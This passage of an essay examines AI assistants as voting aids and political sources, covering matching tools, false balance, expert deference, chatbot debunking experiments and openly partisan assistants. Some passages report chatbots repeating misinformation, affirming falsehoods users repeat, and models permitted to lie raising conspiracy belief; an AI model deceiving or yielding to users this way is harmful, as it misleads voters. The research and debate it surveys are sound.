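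Two other projects measured knowledge directly. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments with young adults, testing a chatbot that drew its answers from official party documents. Using it increased their knowledge of where the parties stood, but had weaker effects on their vote preferences and opinions of the parties. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot based on the state's official voter guide and gave others the guide itself. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions about ballot measures and made them less overconfident, but had no clear effect on turnout or how they voted.

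The weak effects on votes should reassure someone worried about manipulation. But if many people vote for parties that don't fit their views, as the German figures suggest, a tool meant to help them vote by their own values would have to change some votes. The Stanford experiment found a closer fit between preferences and candidates. The study of young adults may have found less because attachment to a party is hard to shift in one session, or because most of its participants had already chosen well.

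### Are the failures fixable?

Many of these errors look fixable. An official list of candidates would stop an assistant from recommending a party that isn't running. Better data on what parties propose would help too. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) tested Mixtral, now an old model, on party positions from a European voting tool. Mixtral was right 82% of the time on its own, and more often when given information compiled by experts.

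In a test before Japan's election of February 2026, five models from three companies recommended the Japanese Communist Party for most left-leaning voter profiles. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) attributes this to which sources the models could access. A company can fix that by supplying better sources, but someone then has to decide which sources are better.

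The scoring is easier still. The assistant could talk with the user, turn her views into answers on a fixed set of issues, and show her those answers so she can correct them. An ordinary program would then apply a published formula, so the same answers would always give the same result, and outsiders could check it. The weak point would be translating what she says into numbers. A remark that immigration is fine but has been too fast could be a 6 or an 8 out of 11, though she could at least see the number and change it.

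Critics mostly object to how poorly assistants now help people vote by their own values, and less to the idea of such help. The Dutch authority called chatbots "not currently suitable as voting aids", and Liberties would allow personalized advice that met high standards of accuracy, transparency and consistency. A researcher on the Dutch audit went further, telling Euronews (2025) that chatbots should decline to give voting advice, as they decline to help people make weapons. Dutch voters would lose little if chatbots did so, since an assistant could send them to StemWijzer, a voting aid. A Californian with 61 candidates for governor may have no such tool, and few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that it is important to ask what the alternative is.

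Better engineering would not fix some problems. If a million Germans had followed Gemini's advice, about 290,000 would have voted for the AfD, compared with about 190,000 under the formula, and no user could have noticed the difference from their own conversation. Voting advice applications can make errors that affect many users too, but a rival party can find them by checking the published method. Campaigns also have a reason to game whichever assistant people use. Strategists have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points, and Velez thinks current tools probably benefit candidates who are louder online.

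An assistant should therefore only compare the parties issue by issue unless it can show the user's answers, the parties' positions and the rule that connects them. If it can show all three, I see little reason to forbid it from adding up a score for each party.

### Are the user's values firm enough?

Even a perfect calculation depends on the user's answers. If people answer pollsters from whatever is on their minds, as Zaller thought, they may answer a voting tool the same way. In the bpb's sample calculation, the best-matching party has 50 points out of 78 and the runner-up has 44. If the user switched from "agree" to "disagree" on a statement that the leader supported and the runner-up opposed, the leader would lose two points and the runner-up would gain two. Two such changes, out of 38 statements, would reverse the order.

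Some of the San Diego voters who favoured renewable power but voted against Proposition 7 may have made a mistake that a matching tool would have caught. Others may have said yes to renewable power because it sounded attractive, then thought harder about their bills when they voted. A tool that treated their first answer as their settled view would have recommended voting against what they wanted.

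An assistant can partly address this by telling the user which answers her result depends on. In the worked example, it could point out that she matches Party A only if wages matter more to her than the other issues. It can also ask for her reasons. One of Zhu and colleagues' interviewees said "you simply had to reason more" than with a tool that only asks for clicks. Others worried that the chatbot had echoed their opinions. *CivicChats* (cichicago) describes a planned test of whether chatbots improve people's justifications for their views on ballot measures, and whether those views stay stable.

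Values that come from party cues are a harder problem. The students in Cohen's study thought well of a welfare plan when their party backed it. If one of them had then described her views on welfare to an assistant, it would have matched her with the party that had supplied them. She would have become more confident without learning anything, as if she had counted the same endorsement twice.

The assistant could avoid some of this by asking about broader aims, such as how much tax she would pay for a more generous safety net. Cohen's students had such preferences, which showed when there were no party labels. But the broader the aim, the more the assistant has to infer about which policies would serve it, and the harder its recommendation is to check. Taylor gave Claude little more than a political label and a candidate she disliked. From that, an assistant can hardly do more than pass on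 what progressive groups recommend, though Taylor could at least look those groups up.

Defenders of value-based advice can reply that these voters will vote anyway, with whatever values they have at the time. That seems right, and it would be odd to deny someone help because her opinions came from her party. But values also rest on beliefs about facts. Suppose an American wants a party that will balance the budget by cutting foreign aid, because she thinks aid takes a quarter of federal spending, when it takes around 1%. An assistant that perfectly matched her to a party on that preference would send her to one whose policy can't balance the budget.

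## The case for saying what the evidence supports

Before helping that voter choose a party, an assistant could correct her mistake about foreign aid. Some people want assistants to routinely state what is known and correct users' mistakes, as a good expert source would, even on questions where this favours one side.

OpenAI's rules already ask an assistant to say what the evidence supports when the question is whether the Earth is flat. Defenders of the expert model would extend this to questions on which the evidence is strong but the public is split, such as whether humans are warming the climate or whether fraud decided the 2020 American election. Accurate answers to those two questions will please more Democrats than Republicans. An answer on rent control that most economists would consider accurate will please more landlords than tenants' unions. Accurate answers needn't favor each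 side equally often, and an assistant that looked for examples to balance them would no longer be following the evidence. OpenAI's rules also allow an assistant to give a view more attention because it is popular, and an assistant that followed the evidence would have to stop doing that.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The best-known research on it concerns climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers printed between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural. About 6% presented only the human contribution. Even if the reporters quoted everyone accurately, a reader who counted the quotes would have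 thought scientists were evenly divided.

Telling readers the true numbers doesn't fully solve this. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which the panel nearly agreed from questions on which it was split, even though they had the count in front of them. An assistant that gives each side a paragraph might therefore mislead people even if it adds that most experts agree with one side.

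Journalists have largely stopped presenting the human contribution to climate change as an open question. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 newspaper articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 and judged about 90% of them accurate on this point.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, see the same danger in having an assistant present every reasonable viewpoint, though they still consider this a useful way to approximate neutrality. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case an assistant that draws equally on both sides will have to use worse sources for one of them.

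### When should a layperson defer?

Deference means adopting a source's judgment because the source made it, not because of the reasons the source gives. Someone who needs an expert can't assess a climate model herself, so it is hard to see how she could choose between two experts who disagree about it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that she look at things a layperson can judge, such as how well each expert answers the other's arguments, each one's credentials, interests and track record, and how many other experts agree with each.

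Track records work well in astronomy. A layperson can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the right day. Track records work less well for policy, because the results take years to arrive and nobody sees what would have happened without the policy.

Agreement among experts is strong evidence if they reached their views independently. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. A disciple who repeats whatever the guru says therefore adds no evidence. Most scientists are partly independent, since they read the same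 textbooks but can build a reputation by showing that a colleague is wrong.

By these standards, an assistant is better as a source on what experts think than as another expert. It learned about the climate from what scientists wrote, so its agreement with them adds almost no evidence that they are right. Agreement between ChatGPT and Claude also adds little evidence, because they learned from much of the same text.

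Assistants have a mixed record of reporting facts accurately. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But when the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Repeating a false claim can also lead some models to affirm it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the share of responses affirming a repeated falsehood ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the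 model.

An assistant can make deference safer by naming the experts it relies on. The user can then apply Goldman's tests to a panel of climate scientists or economists, which is easier than applying them to the assistant.

### Sorting a policy question

In November 2024 Californians voted on Proposition 33, which would have repealed a 1995 state law on rent control. That law stops cities from limiting rents on single-family houses and newer apartments, and from limiting what a landlord charges a new tenant. Suppose a tenant in Sacramento had asked an assistant whether to support the measure.

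There is good evidence about a similar change. In 1994 San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings, but only those built before 1980, so Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) could compare them with similar, slightly newer buildings. Tenants in the controlled buildings moved less and were more likely to stay in the city. Their landlords reduced the number of homes they rented out by 15%, by redeveloping buildings or selling to people who would live there. The economists estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5%.

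That evidence comes from one city, but other evidence is mostly consistent with it. Konstantin Kholodilin's 2024 review of 112 studies found that rent control usually holds down rents in the homes it covers, but often raises rents elsewhere and discourages building. In a 2012 poll of prominent American economists, 81% disagreed and 2% agreed that rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing in cities such as New York and San Francisco.

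An assistant could sort the tenant's question like this:

| Kind of question | Question | What the assistant could say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | What would Proposition 33 do? | It would let cities adopt stricter rent control, but would not impose any itself. |
| Fact | What happened in San Francisco? | Covered tenants stayed longer, and landlords offered fewer homes for rent. |
| Prediction | Would tenants in newly covered homes be more likely to stay? | Very probably, in any city that used its new powers. |
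| Prediction | Would there be fewer homes to rent? | Probably. How many fewer depends on the rules each city chose. |
| Prediction | How many cities would use the powers? | Nobody knows. |
| Value | Should a current tenant's security count for more than a later tenant's rent? | That is for the voter to decide. |

A reticent assistant might say much the same about the facts and the values, but on the predictions it would probably report that supporters expect rent control to protect tenants and critics expect it to reduce supply. An expert source would say that both are probably right. That answer is more useful to the tenant, who might otherwise think she had to choose which side to believe.

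It still doesn't settle how she should vote. Suppose a city's rules would save 10,000 current tenants $200 a month each and cost 40,000 later tenants $50 a month each. The savings and the costs both come to $2 million a month, and no study could show which group matters more. An economist who calls rent control bad policy has usually also made a judgment about how to weigh the two groups, for example by counting a dollar the same whoever gets it. If the assistant repeated the economist's conclusion as a finding, it would pass on that judgment without telling the tenant.

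### Do corrections change what people believe?

An assistant's corrections do little good if people ignore them. Most research on whether people accept such corrections has tested conspiracy theories, whose believers have a reputation for resisting evidence.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo turned each description into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which tried to talk them out of it by answering their evidence. The others discussed an unrelated topic. After three rounds, or about eight minutes, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% among those who discussed it, and the effect was still there two months later.

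Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* later described problems with the study, including inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. The researchers' corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

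The model in that study had instructions to persuade, whereas an expert source mainly informs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether this matters by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, with 1,290 believers, the average fall in belief on the 100-point scale was as follows:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
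| --- | --- |
| Original: the model persuades with evidence | 10.9 |
| The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the original. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so informing people may work somewhat better or worse than persuading them. But Costello and colleagues put the chance that informing keeps at least half of the original effect at 97% or more. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, by 11.8 after a single tailored message, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

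These are big effects for a short conversation, but most people did not abandon their theory. In the original version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and about one in six of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

Other trials support this. The AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, published its first release in November 2026. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the review found that conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would leave a person who started in the middle of the group with weaker conspiracy beliefs than about two-thirds of the group had at the start. This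 result doesn't show how much assistants change people's views on candidates and policies.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI that checked their particular claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply being told the claims were wrong.

### A test during an election

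In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which means correcting false claims before people read them, on 5,432 registered American voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. GPT-4o wrote rebuttals of rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article. In each format, some got the rebuttals and others got material on unrelated election topics. Everyone then read real articles promoting the rumours.

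The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a 0-to-10 scale. When the researchers contacted 4,385 of the participants again in the week after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. Belief in rumours that the rebuttals hadn't covered fell by about half a point, and nearly all of that effect lasted.

The rebuttals also raised confidence that the national vote count would be accurate, by 0.16 points. After the election this gain had shrunk to 0.08, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Donald Trump's victory had made Republicans much more confident in the count, a change several times larger than any effect of the rebuttals. The rebuttals never had a significant effect on people's confidence that their own ballot, or those in their county, would be counted correctly.

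These effects are much smaller than the ones for conspiracy theories. A third of a point on this scale equals about three points out of 100. One reason is that Linegar and colleagues didn't restrict the sample to believers. Democrats began at about 2.5 out of 10, so they had little room to fall. Everyone also saw the same material, whereas participants in the other experiments got responses to their own reasons. The small effects may be closer to what a general notice about elections in an assistant would achieve.

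### Experts make mistakes

In a survey published in 1979, 90% of American economists agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) found that fast-food restaurants in New Jersey had not cut jobs after the state raised its minimum wage. By 2013, when the University of Chicago asked prominent economists whether a federal minimum of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34% agreed and 32% disagreed. If an assistant had reported the earlier consensus in 1980, it would have been accurate but would have given many voters too much confidence in that consensus.

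Defenders can reply that presenting the two sides as equal in 1980 would have misreported what economists thought, and that nobody knew then which consensus would break down. The assistant could still have explained what the agreement was based on. A prediction that comes mostly from theory deserves less confidence than one that has held up in many cities, and a user can understand that distinction without knowing any economics. The company can also update the answer for everyone when the evidence changes.

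Experts' values can also influence what they report as fact. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no hypothesis is ever certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a rent law will reduce the number of homes for rent. An expert who worries most about future tenants might think this is enough to say that it will, while one who worries most about evictions might want 95%.

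Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. An assistant could do the same by saying "probably" or "about 80%". Rudner had anticipated this reply and pointed out that settling on 80% still means accepting a claim about the probability. He seems to be right, but that judgment does less harm than leaving the probability out. A voter who hears 80% when the best estimate is 75% is hardly misled, while one who hears only that the law will reduce supply doesn't know there is any doubt.

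### The line between fact and value

Some critics doubt that anyone can separate facts from values as neatly as the table above does. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that words such as "cruel" describe and evaluate at the same time. The rent control debate has many such words. People can say that a tenant who left after a rent increase "moved" or "was displaced". San Francisco "lost" rental homes when landlords sold them to owner-occupiers, but people still lived in them.

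An assistant can often avoid the problem by choosing a plainer description. It can say that 15% fewer homes in the affected buildings were for rent, and that landlords had sold some of them to owner-occupiers. This won't always work, because someone still has to decide that the number of rental homes is worth mentioning. Some cases are clear, though, even if the line between fact and value is blurred. Foreign aid's share of the budget is a question of fact, while whether a country owes anything to foreigners is a question of value. When the assistant can't tell which kind of question a claim raises, it should treat it as one of value, because leaving a judgment to the user does less harm than presenting its own as fact.

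### Users who stop checking

People who get used to correct answers may stop checking for errors. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study, describing it as peer-reviewed and the most relevant, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted the study in 2017. A user who trusted the answer would have had no reason to look further.

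The conspiracy experiments suggest, though, that people don't simply defer to AI. When the model told participants that their theory was false but gave no evidence, belief fell only about a third as much as it did with evidence. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations also worked on those with little trust in it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the corrections work even when people take the AI for a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that being recognizable as AI is a handicap. A source's reputation still matters somewhat, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot's corrections are weaker when people are warned that it is biased. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language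 models*, Wang (2026) found that people who already accepted the scientific consensus on climate change were more likely to find ChatGPT's answers credible, so those who most need correcting may be the least inclined to believe it.

But few people can check a dozen facts in an eight-minute conversation, so accepting an assistant's evidence also depends partly on trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Models that were free to lie substantially raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.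 So whether this kind of persuasion leaves people better informed depends mostly on the company's instructions to the model, and users can't tell what those are from how convincing it sounds.

The tenant in Sacramento can check a claim if the assistant makes that easy. If it tells her that most economists expect rent control to reduce the supply of rental homes, and links to the poll, she can confirm this in half a minute. The voter Downs describes is unlikely to spend much longer than that on checking.

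## The case for openly partial assistants, in variety

Some people think every assistant has a political standpoint, whatever its maker intends. They conclude that makers should declare those standpoints and let users choose among many assistants. A voter who won't check an assistant's facts may still want to know its politics, as she would with a newspaper.

"There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a United Nations conference in 2026, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He wants many assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press". Because most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, he helped start Project Tapestry, whose members would train one open model together. Each member would keep its own texts and share only the numbers the model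 learns from them. Anyone could then adapt the model to their language, values and "political views", as Maddyness quotes him.

LeCun says little about whether such an assistant should announce its leaning, an idea familiar from journalism. The writer David Weinberger argued in 2009 that "transparency is the new objectivity", because readers who can see a reporter's sources and values don't have to simply trust that the reporter is fair.

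A few chatbot makers have declared a political side. The founder of GIPPR, an early chatbot, describes it as centre-right in Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan*. But a maker can be open about its standpoint and still have an ugly one. Andrew Torba, who runs the social network Gab, called the right-wing leaning of Gab's assistant Arya a "foundational feature", according to Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. He was celebrating an episode in which Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced antisemitic content.

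### Two proposals

Fisher and colleagues discuss two ways to approximate neutrality with partial assistants. In "reflective neutrality", each user gets an assistant that shares her political leaning. The name comes from therapists, who repeat a patient's thought back to her to stay neutral. A company could do this by retraining a small part of the model for each user, or simply by giving the model different instructions for each one.

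Downs's voter might welcome such an assistant, since she wants someone with her aims to do the reading for her. But an assistant can share her aims without always sharing her conclusions. In the earlier worked example, an endorsement from a source that shared the voter's interests raised her confidence because the source had judged the measure for itself. An assistant that endorses whatever people with her politics already favour tells her only what she could have guessed. A useful assistant would sometimes tell a supporter of renewable power that a measure such as Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it.

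The other proposal, "neutrality through diversity", counts neutrality across all the systems in use. Each assistant may lean as it likes, as long as their answers to a question *x* differ enough from one another:

Var(*M*₁(*x*), *M*₂(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)) > *k*

Here *M*₁(*x*) is the first assistant's answer, and *k* is the least variation that counts as diverse. The idea comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that ideas should compete as goods do in a market. The formula is a rather loose test. It weights every assistant equally, so ten assistants spread across the political spectrum would pass even if 90% of people used the same one. An assistant could also add variation by inventing falsehoods, and Fisher and colleagues list misinformation among the risks.

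### What a known leaning tells a voter

Openly partisan news has a long history. Almost 90% of the American urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their tie to a party, according to research that the political scientist Andy Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. The politics of think tanks are often as easy to identify. When the conservative Heritage Foundation opposes a tax increase, a reader learns little about whether the increase is a good idea. If the liberal Center for American Progress opposed it too, she would have reason to examine the proposal more closely.

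Voters do seem to read newspapers this way. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight (2011) found that newspaper endorsements influenced American voters, but that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat had less influence than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper.

Suppose a voter is 50% sure that a tax cut would be good for her. A conservative assistant endorses 95% of the tax cuts that would be good for her and 75% of those that would be bad. Its endorsement should raise her confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%. But if it opposes the tax cut, her confidence should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. Now add a liberal assistant with the opposite habits, which endorses 25% of the good tax cuts and 5% of the bad ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, she can expect these results from asking both:

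| Conservative assistant | Liberal assistant | How often this happens | Confidence that the tax cut is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For | For | 14% | 86% |
| For | Against | 71% | 50% |
| Against | For | 1% | 50% |
| Against | Against | 14% | 14% |

Usually the assistants disagree as expected, and their verdicts leave her as unsure as before. But they agree on more than a quarter of tax cuts, and she can then be 86% sure of the answer. Without the labels, she might take the conservative assistant for a neutral source that is right 80% of the time, and its endorsement would make her 80% sure when she should be 56% sure.

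People don't discount a known bias this exactly. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models influence even users who know about the bias, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning removed only part of ChatGPT's persuasive effect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the newspaper analogy is also limited because assistants send each user a different message. Rivals can't see these private conversations, so they can't attack them the next day as they can a partisan newspaper.

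### Partial sources that both sides trust

Conflict mediation offers some hope that a source known to favor one side can serve both. Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach (1991) described "insider-partial" mediators, whom people trust because of their ties to the conflict and the people in it. In 1987, for example, Nicaragua's Sandinista government turned to Cardinal Miguel Obando y Bravo, one of its best-known critics, as a go-between with the Contra rebels.

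Andrew Kydd's 2003 model of mediation suggests why partiality can even help. A mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to urge each side to back down whether or not the facts support it, so neither side should believe him. An ally who advises restraint is more credible because he wants his side to get its way.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, mention insider-partial mediators and suggest research on assistants that are openly aligned with one view but broadly trusted. By Kydd's logic, a conservative assistant would be well placed to tell conservatives that a rumour of election fraud is false. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gives this some support. It tested chatbots whose party users knew, and those that defied expectations of their party reduced polarization.

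But Nicaraguans had known the cardinal for years, and he had to live in the country afterwards. An assistant has no such ties, and its maker can change its politics overnight.

### Which assistants do partisans choose?

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* opposes building rival conservative chatbots because they would further polarize an already split information system. This objection assumes people will choose the assistant that agrees with them, and to some extent they do. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

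He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, offered 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots. They described one as using news sources such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other as using sources such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. These figures probably overstate how partisan people's choices would be in practice, because nobody could choose a neutral chatbot. Even without that option, more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning one.

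Partisans may also misjudge what they are choosing. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study rated answers without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the conservative side of an issue gave Claude's default answers an average of 0.64 and Grok's 0.60. Some Republicans who choose Grok for its politics might prefer Claude's answers if they didn't see the models' names.

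People can choose an assistant that shares their politics without ending up misinformed. In another experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both chatbots. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that people gained less trust in true headlines when both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own views. But both chatbots were told to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and both were usually right. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points. Partisan assistants are therefore much less worrying if they differ in emphasis than if they differ on the facts.

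Users' choices could also push assistants further apart if companies train each one on its own users' reactions. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy got 90% of its feedback from Democrats, and the other 90% from Republicans. The copies then disagreed on 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model. The 90% split was a deliberate stress test, so real assistants would probably diverge less. In one test on a smaller model, replacing the separate feedback with feedback from the whole public cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

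Supporters of variety might welcome some divergence, but it would be undeclared. Someone who had picked an assistant for its moderate views might not notice that the views had changed.

### The approval cost of balance

Stray and colleagues would rather have an AI source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. They accept that some assistants may be advocates, but call widely trusted ones "an essential public good".

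Their study, PARETO, suggests that users would give up fairly little for such a source. It compared answers written for one side with balanced answers, which gave each side a short paragraph. Among people on the conservative side, average approval fell from 0.74 for answers written for their side to 0.68 for balanced ones. On the liberal side it fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Both losses are under 10%, and when people were asked whether the answer was fair, the loss was 2% at most.

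Balanced answers lost much more approval on some issues, including 26% of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14% of liberals' approval on defunding the police. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Ratings of single answers also can't show which app people would keep opening, and a small but steady preference could decide that.

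Still, balanced assistants should be able to find an audience. In the research that Free Systems describes, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they seemed unslanted. Partial assistants could exist alongside balanced ones, just as British newspapers that openly back parties have long existed alongside broadcasters with a legal duty of impartiality.

### What would make variety work?

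Users would need a real choice of assistants, and at present their choice is narrow. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). In American broadcasting, the Fairness Doctrine required stations from 1949 to present contrasting views on controversial issues, partly because frequencies were limited. Regulators dropped it in 1987, partly because Americans by then had many other sources. By that reasoning, the case for partial assistants is weak while most people use one or two products, and would get stronger if they used more.

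A new brand doesn't always mean a new assistant, either. Truth Search, the assistant on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, relies on another company's answer engine, Perplexity. When Brookings gave Truth Search two political quizzes, the assistant cited conservative outlets but scored as liberal on both. Gab's Arya scored far to the right on both, but it changed its answers to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Brookings concedes that quizzes are a crude test, but a user who relied on Truth Search's branding could badly misread its answers.

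A useful label would therefore have to describe how an assistant behaves, not only what its maker says about it. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down an assistant's leanings, for example into economic and social ones, and list likely sources of bias such as its training data. Each country would need its own version, and someone would have to update the label whenever the model changed. The researchers leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

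Finally, users would have to consult more than one assistant. The voter in the tax example learns much less if she asks only the conservative one. Hearing from the other side may also have social benefits. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,069 partisans talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Some discussed immigration with a chatbot that spoke as a typical supporter of the other party, while the others discussed cats and dogs. Talking to the chatbot that represented the other party reduced animosity.

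But those participants had been recruited for a study, and Downs's voter is unlikely to open a second app. A company could instead show her answers from a liberal and a conservative assistant side by side. If the answers were short, they would look much like PARETO's balanced answers, except that each side would have chosen its own arguments.

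## How far assistants move political opinions

All four positions assume that an assistant's answers can change what people think about politics. The effect on an electorate depends on how many voters the answers reach and how far they move those voters, much like Zaller's two steps of receiving and accepting a message. Most experiments measure only how far people move, because researchers pay every participant to have a political conversation. If only one voter in a thousand talks politics with a chatbot, and it moves each of those voters by ten points, average opinion will move by a hundredth of a point.

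### How often politics comes up

Zu's figure of 3.9% uses a broad definition of politics, which covers elections and wars but also requests to explain a welfare benefit or draft a complaint to a government agency. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. About three-quarters of the conversations came from public ChatGPT services whose users had agreed to the release of their chats. The rest came from a site for comparing models and from links people had chosen to share. None of these groups is a representative sample of users or of voters.

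Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives a much lower figure, about half a percent. It uses data that Anthropic released on American conversations in April and May 2026, and counts only those whose main subject was politics or public records. Politics ranked 66th of 189 subjects, level with home furnishing. About half of these political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3% advice or a recommendation. So about one in 6,700 of all the conversations ended in political advice or a recommendation. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic (2026) introduced for this release, assigned the labels.

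Anthropic later examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September, shortly before the midterm elections. Velez and colleagues cite three figures from that analysis, which appear here with the other two:

| Conversations | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three public datasets, 2023–2025 | Any message about politics, government or public services | 3.9% |
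| Claude, United States, April–May 2026 | Main subject is politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| Claude, United States, September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, United States, September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, United States, September 2026 | Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

The September figures all describe the same conversations, so 5.75% and 0.51% differ only because they use different definitions. For example, someone who asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is discussing public policy but not an election. The two figures of about half a percent match partly by coincidence, since one covers politics in general during the spring and the other covers elections and voting in the autumn. People also use Claude mainly for work and school, so other assistants may get more political questions.

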